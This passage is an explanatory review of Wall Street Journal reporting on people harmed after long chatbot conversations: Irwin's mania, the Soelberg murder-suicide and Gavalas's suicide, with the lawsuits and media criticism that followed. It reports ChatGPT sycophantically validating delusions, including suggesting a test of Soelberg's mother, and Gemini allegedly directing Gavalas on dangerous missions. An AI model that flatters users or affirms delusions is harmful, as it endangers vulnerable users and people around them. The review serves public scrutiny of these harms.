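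On 26 May he became aggressive towards his sister, and his mother took him to the emergency room, where doctors diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms. He entered a mental-health hospital and signed himself out a day later, against medical advice. On the drive home he threatened to jump out of the car, and a county crisis team took him back to the hospital, where he stayed for 17 days. In late June he had another manic episode and spent a few more days in hospital. He lost his job, moved in with his parents and deleted ChatGPT from his phone. When the article appeared, he said he was doing much better.

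The replies are examples of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. It arises partly because companies train chatbots using people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it was withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it was too flattering. Irwin's worst conversations came in May, so withdrawing the update had not solved the problem.

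Futurism called the case an example of "ChatGPT psychosis". The broader term, AI psychosis, is an informal name for delusions or mania that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis, and Jargon did not use it in the article. The term can mislead because it implies that the chatbot caused the illness, when often we know only that the illness and the chatbot use happened at the same time.

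### How much the chat log proves

Jargon interviewed Irwin and his mother and read all his exchanges with ChatGPT from 1 May onwards. This was much better evidence than she had for Westfield, where she had to rely on what people said about pictures they had not seen. Irwin's chats recorded what he asked and how ChatGPT replied before anyone knew the outcome.

But Irwin had been discussing the theory since March, and the log Jargon reviewed starts in May, so it cannot show how he first came to believe in the theory or whether the update that OpenAI withdrew in April played a part. Mania can cause grand ideas and sleeplessness, so some of the conversations may have been a symptom of an episode that had already begun. The log's most convincing evidence is that Irwin repeatedly doubted his state of mind and the chatbot reassured him each time. He told Jargon he would have gone to his mother for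 help if it had confirmed his fears. Nobody can test that, but it fits the messages. "Made them worse" is a fair description, and the article did not need to show that ChatGPT made him ill.

The article was less careful about the wider danger. Jargon wrote that the case suggested a threat "potentially greater than the hazards of social media or screen addiction", attributing this view to mental-health experts and online-safety advocates. This warning was far stronger than anything in her fairly permissive advice about children's screens. The one mental-health expert she quoted, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, said that people tend to trust technology too much and that constant validation can blur the line between technology and reality, but did not compare the threat with social media or screen addiction.

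OpenAI did not dispute the account. A spokeswoman said the company was trying to make ChatGPT less likely to unintentionally worsen users' existing harmful behaviour. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research there, said such conversations were rare and therefore unfamiliar to the model, though she gave no figure. She said OpenAI was training it to recognise distress. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI the year before after more than six years there, said there had been evidence for years that sycophancy was a safety risk. He said companies were trading off work on it "against shipping new models".

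The article's last line disclosed that News Corp, which owns the Journal, has a content-licensing deal with OpenAI. The coverage was harsher than one would expect if the deal had influenced it.

### Whether ChatGPT "admitted" anything

The headline came from a prompt Gajdosik typed while looking through her son's conversations, "please self-report what went wrong". She did not mention his condition. ChatGPT answered that it had failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic episode, and that it "gave the illusion of sentient companionship". Jargon wrote that the bot "fessed up", and listed the self-report among her evidence. The Journal went further in a notification to subscribers, calling it "a stunning moment of self reflection".

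The media critic Parker Molloy (2025) objected the next day in *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*. She argued that someone had asked a language model to analyze what went wrong, and it had generated text that resembled an analysis. Calling this an admission, she wrote, made the product look like the culprit and took attention away from the company that built it. Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI hype, similarly wrote on social media that ChatGPT "can't admit anything, nor self-report".

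They were right about the word, because we believe a person's admission partly because he had reason to hide the information and loses something by revealing it, whereas a chatbot loses nothing by apologizing. Gajdosik also assumed in the request that something had gone wrong, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users will probably agree with that too. Futurism suggested that the confession was "almost certainly just another case of it telling us what we want to hear". A simple check would have been to ask several times in neutral words, or to ask what had gone well, and compare the answers. Jargon did not report doing so.

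Still, the self-report has some value. If the model had access to the earlier messages, as its answer suggests, it could describe them much as an outside reader would. Its main criticism is accurate, since the log shows that the chatbot failed to bring Irwin back to reality. The answer also makes Vallone's explanation less convincing. The model could sensibly describe a possible manic episode when asked to, so it had some ability to recognize the warning signs but didn't use it while Irwin was talking to it.

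The self-report cannot explain why ChatGPT flattered Irwin. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, a rival AI company, asked one of its Claude models how it had added 36 and 59. The model described carrying the one, as schools teach. Their analysis of its internal workings showed that it had instead combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. In a later experiment, Anthropic's researchers planted concepts directly in the internal processing of several models and asked whether they noticed anything. The best model detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. Molloy's statement that there is no introspection, only pattern matching, may therefore be too strong, but a chatbot's explanation of its own failures is still unreliable. To find the cause of the flattery, a reporter would need OpenAI's training records and test results.

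Molloy praised the underlying reporting, writing that Jargon had "uncovered some damning facts". She wanted the Journal to lead with Brundage, whose remark she called "the smoking gun", and proposed the headline "OpenAI Knew Its AI Was Dangerous, Kept It Running Anyway". Jargon didn't have enough evidence for that headline. Molloy put quotation marks around a long sentence in which Jargon had paraphrased Brundage, though only his remark about shipping new models was a direct quotation. She also described him as a company insider, although he had left OpenAI months before Irwin's conversations began. His time there makes his criticism credible, but Jargon's article contained no internal document to support it.

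## Two deaths after long chatbot conversations: Soelberg and Gavalas

A tip from a resident of Greenwich, Connecticut, led Jargon to her next case. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, had killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after months of posting his ChatGPT conversations on social media. Jargon and Sam Kessler, a data reporter in New York, wrote *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025), which The Wall Street Journal published later that month.

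With Irwin, Jargon had been able to read the messages themselves. For Soelberg, she and Kessler had nearly 23 hours of video from Instagram and YouTube, much of it showing him scrolling through his chats. They also had 72 pages of police reports, public records, and interviews with friends and neighbours. They told readers they did not have the full chat log. Soelberg had chosen what to post, and he was documenting what he called an "awakening", so he had little reason to film a conversation in which ChatGPT disagreed with him.

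### What ChatGPT affirmed

In the chats he did post, ChatGPT almost always agreed with him. It said a Chinese restaurant receipt contained references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demon. When he said that his mother and her friend had tried to drug him through his car's air vents, it replied that it believed him. In July he suspected that somebody had tampered with a bottle of vodka to kill him, and asked ChatGPT whether he was crazy. It said he wasn't and that his vigilance was "fully justified". When he asked for an objective assessment of his mental state, it put his risk of delusion at "near zero".

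The worst exchanges are probably those about a printer that Soelberg shared with his mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, who was 83. He thought it was watching him because it blinked when he walked past. ChatGPT told him to unplug it, move it to another room and write down how she reacted. It said that if she got angry, she was protecting something, "whether complicit or unaware". In other exchanges ChatGPT mostly endorsed suspicions he already had, but here it gave him a way to test his mother that treated annoyance about the printer as evidence against her.

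ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves details from earlier conversations and supplies them to later ones, may have made this worse. It can lead the chatbot to treat a suspicion from one conversation as established fact in the next. Soelberg posted what seems to be a screenshot of his saved memories, including a description of "Bobby", the persona he treated as a friend. Jargon and Kessler could not tell whether he had also turned on a second setting, which lets the chatbot draw on all past chats.

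### His earlier illness

Soelberg was unstable long before he used ChatGPT. He moved in with his mother in 2018, after his divorce, and police reports from that year on describe alcoholism and suicide threats and attempts. His former wife sought a restraining order in 2019. Police arrested him that July after someone reported a man ramming his car into parked cars, according to Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man's Delusions*. He had been out of work since 2021, and his mother had told friends she wanted him to move out.

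The order of events in his last year is harder to interpret. He first mentioned chatbots on Instagram in October 2024. That December he told a childhood friend, Mike Schmitt, that he had a "connection to the divine", and ended the friendship when Schmitt would not accept it. The chats became increasingly delusional only in May 2025. So at least one grand belief seems to have come before the worst conversations, although he was already using chatbots when he told Schmitt about it.

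Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, reviewed Soelberg's accounts for the Journal and found common psychotic themes in them. In the past year, he had treated 12 patients who were hospitalized for mental-health emergencies involving AI. "Psychosis thrives when reality stops pushing back," he said, and he thought AI could soften that resistance. The evidence supports this claim, which is more modest than saying that ChatGPT made Soelberg ill. ChatGPT went along with nearly everything Soelberg said, while Schmitt challenged him and lost his friendship.

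Jargon and Kessler were also careful not to overstate how unusual the case was. They wrote that it "appears to be the first documented murder" involving a troubled person who had used a chatbot extensively. This wording allows for unnoticed earlier cases and does not claim that the chatbot caused the killing. Newser's *This Tragic Murder-Suicide Has an AI Component* (2025) quoted the full sentence. Gizmodo's *Connecticut Man's Case Believed to Be First Murder-Suicide Associated With AI Psychosis* kept some of the caution but used "AI psychosis", an informal label for chatbot-related delusions, in its headline.

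### OpenAI's reply and the two lawsuits

OpenAI said it was deeply saddened and had contacted the Greenwich police. It also said ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. In the public chats, Jargon and Kessler found that the chatbot had suggested emergency services, but in response to his claim that he had been poisoned. That advice would be sensible after a real poisoning, but it treats a delusion of poisoning as true.

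After the Journal asked about the case, OpenAI published a blog post promising an update that would help to keep people in distress "grounded in reality", in the Journal's paraphrase. The New York Times had published an article the same day about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long chats with ChatGPT, so Jargon and Kessler's reporting may not have been the reason for the post. Gizmodo thought that both stories and the other recent cases had probably played a part. Soelberg's conversations were very long, and OpenAI admitted in the post that its safeguards fell short in lengthy ones, as WABC's *ChatGPT believed to have played role in Connecticut murder-suicide* (2025) reported.

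Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft in a California state court on 11 December 2025. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes the suit as the first to link a chatbot to a homicide. The estate alleges that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's safeguards when it launched GPT-4o in 2024 and compressed months of safety testing into a week. OpenAI said in a statement that it would review the filings, but did not address the merits. Adams had never used ChatGPT, so the defendants cannot argue that she should have known better than to trust it.

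The estate's main difficulty is that it lacks the complete chat log. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand it over, citing confidentiality. Collins and colleagues reported that none of the public chats show Soelberg discussing killing his mother or himself. His videos are good evidence that ChatGPT encouraged him to see her as an enemy, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether violence ever came up.

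On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the case with others against OpenAI, 13 in all, so they could share evidence and rulings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The cases listed in Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) include Irwin v. OpenAI, brought by the man in Jargon's first chatbot story.

Soelberg's estate filed a separate suit in federal court on 29 December 2025. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause it because of the state case, and Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's death was a different question from whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Hagens Berman, the law firm behind the suit, correctly lists this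 as a denied motion to dismiss, but Seeborg decided only that the case could go ahead in his court and made no finding about what ChatGPT did. The firm lists the case as active and names a different judge, William H. Orrick.

### Jonathan Gavalas

The Greenwich coverage brought Jargon another tip, about Jonathan Gavalas, 36, of Jupiter, Florida. He died by suicide in early October 2025, about two months after he began talking to Google's chatbot Gemini. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) told his story on 4 March, the day his father sued Google. 9to5Google's *Google responds to wrongful death lawsuit in Gemini-related suicide* credited the Journal with reporting the suit first.

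Joel Gavalas told Jargon that his son Jonathan loved life and found humour in everything. They worked together at Joel's debt-relief business, where Jonathan ran daily operations, and often made pizza on Sunday afternoons. Jonathan was estranged from his wife but had no known mental-health problems. He once said that Gemini had convinced him AI could be real, which his father found odd but not alarming. In late September he abruptly quit the company, although the two had recently talked about opening another office. "He went dark on me," Joel said. About two weeks after Jonathan's death, Joel searched his son's computer and found chat logs that came to 2,000 printed pages.

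Jargon had three kinds of source, and she usually told readers which one she was using:

| What the article reports | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Jonathan had no known mental-health problems and left his job suddenly | His father |
| Gemini sympathised about his marriage and discussed whether AI could be sentient | Transcripts |
| Gemini said several times that it was a language model in a role play, and sometimes tried to end the conversation | Transcripts |
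| Gemini called him "my king" | The lawsuit |
| Gemini sent him to a storage facility near Miami's airport to intercept a humanoid robot that would serve as its body | The lawsuit |
| He went there with knives, and no truck came | What he told Gemini |
| Gemini suggested that federal agents were watching him and that he couldn't trust his father | Not stated |
| He repeatedly said he was afraid to die and worried about his family | Transcripts |

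The most startling events come from the complaint, which the family's lawyers wrote to win a case. The lawyers presumably had the same log, but they selected from it. Jargon read the transcripts herself and reported facts that help Google, such as Gemini's reminders that it was a language model. Gemini broke character when it gave those reminders, although the story then resumed. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint's allegation, quoted by 9to5Google, that Google designed Gemini "to never break character".

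Jargon also left out the allegation that other news organisations found most alarming. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) led with the claim that Gemini had directed Gavalas to stage a "catastrophic accident" near the airport and destroy all records and witnesses. In Jargon's version, he was looking for a robot. Her version is less sensational, but if the allegation is true, strangers were also in danger, and she should have told readers about it.

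Jargon discussed the role of voice. According to the suit, Gavalas's harmless conversations became dangerous after he started using Gemini Live, which lets users talk aloud with the chatbot. He had also upgraded to a version that can detect and respond to emotion in a user's voice. He called it "kind of creepy" and "way too real". Jargon cited researchers in Germany and Denmark who think voice may blur the boundary between people and chatbots more than text does. That is still a theory, and the effect of the voice cannot be separated from everything else that was happening to him in a single case.

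### Google's defence and the full log

Google said in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that its models generally handle such conversations well but "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". It added that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". Jay Edelson, the lawyer for Gavalas's father and for Adams's estate, told O'Brien that the "not perfect" remark was what you would say about a wrong recipe for kung pao chicken. He also said it was unclear whether Google's systems had ever flagged the worst conversations to a human reviewer.

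The Journal tested the second remark against the full log in an analysis published in April 2026. The log contained 4,732 messages, the figure in the title of The Asia Business Daily's *A Tragedy Born from 4,732 Chats* (2026). The Journal counted at least 12 times when Gemini tried to steer Gavalas back to reality, and seven when it mentioned a crisis line.

So Google's statement was broadly accurate. What Gemini did after each warning matters more than the low count of seven in 4,732, since most of the messages were presumably not about suicide and did not call for a hotline number. Jargon had already reported in March that the role play resumed after the reminders, and that on his last day Gemini both encouraged him and referred him to a hotline. The referrals do not excuse the encouragement. The counts also suggest that Gemini could detect the danger at least some of the time, as ChatGPT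 apparently could when Irwin's mother questioned it, but that detecting it did not make Gemini stop.

In court Google has relied on a different argument. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) summarizes a July filing in which the company argued that the family cannot bring an injury claim over a "hazard" that consists of words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI model. Google also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers the use of tools like Gemini. A judge who accepted this could end the case without deciding whether Jargon's account, or the complaint's, was right.

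### An award entry and a Minnesota bill

The Journal's chatbot coverage was a finalist for technology reporting by a large newsroom at the Online Journalism Awards. The entry, *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, explains how three reporters divided the work. Jargon interviewed people who had suffered delusions and followed up on the tips about Soelberg and Gavalas. Sam Schechner, a technology reporter in Paris, talked to academics and doctors and enlisted Kessler to collect ChatGPT conversations that users had made public. Their study of those conversations appeared in early August 2025. Kessler then helped Jargon find Soelberg's videos.

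The prize entry is less precise than the articles. In the entry, "nearly 23 hours" of video became "dozens of hours", and the case that "appears to be the first" became "the first known killing linked to an AI chatbot". The articles are the better record because newsrooms write such entries to win prizes.

Minnesota House committee papers from March 2026 include the full text of Jargon's article on Gavalas, along with a letter about HF 3893, a bill to regulate AI in psychotherapy. In the letter, TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, asked legislators to narrow the bill by limiting the definition of "therapeutic communication" to real therapy and replacing "emotional distress" with references to suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

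Gavalas's case is awkward for both sides. He was using a general-purpose chatbot, so a law on psychotherapy might not have covered him. But he had gone to Gemini upset about his marriage, and its replies were sympathetic, which is close to what many people want from a therapist. TechNet's second change would also have delayed any protection. Gavalas had been upset from his early conversations, and by the suit's account he spent September on missions for the chatbot before the conversations turned to his death.

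Jargon was still the Journal's Family & Tech columnist in 2026, based in Los Angeles and writing weekly. The Gavalas article ended with a form for readers to say whether they or anyone they knew had had an unexpected encounter with a chatbot.
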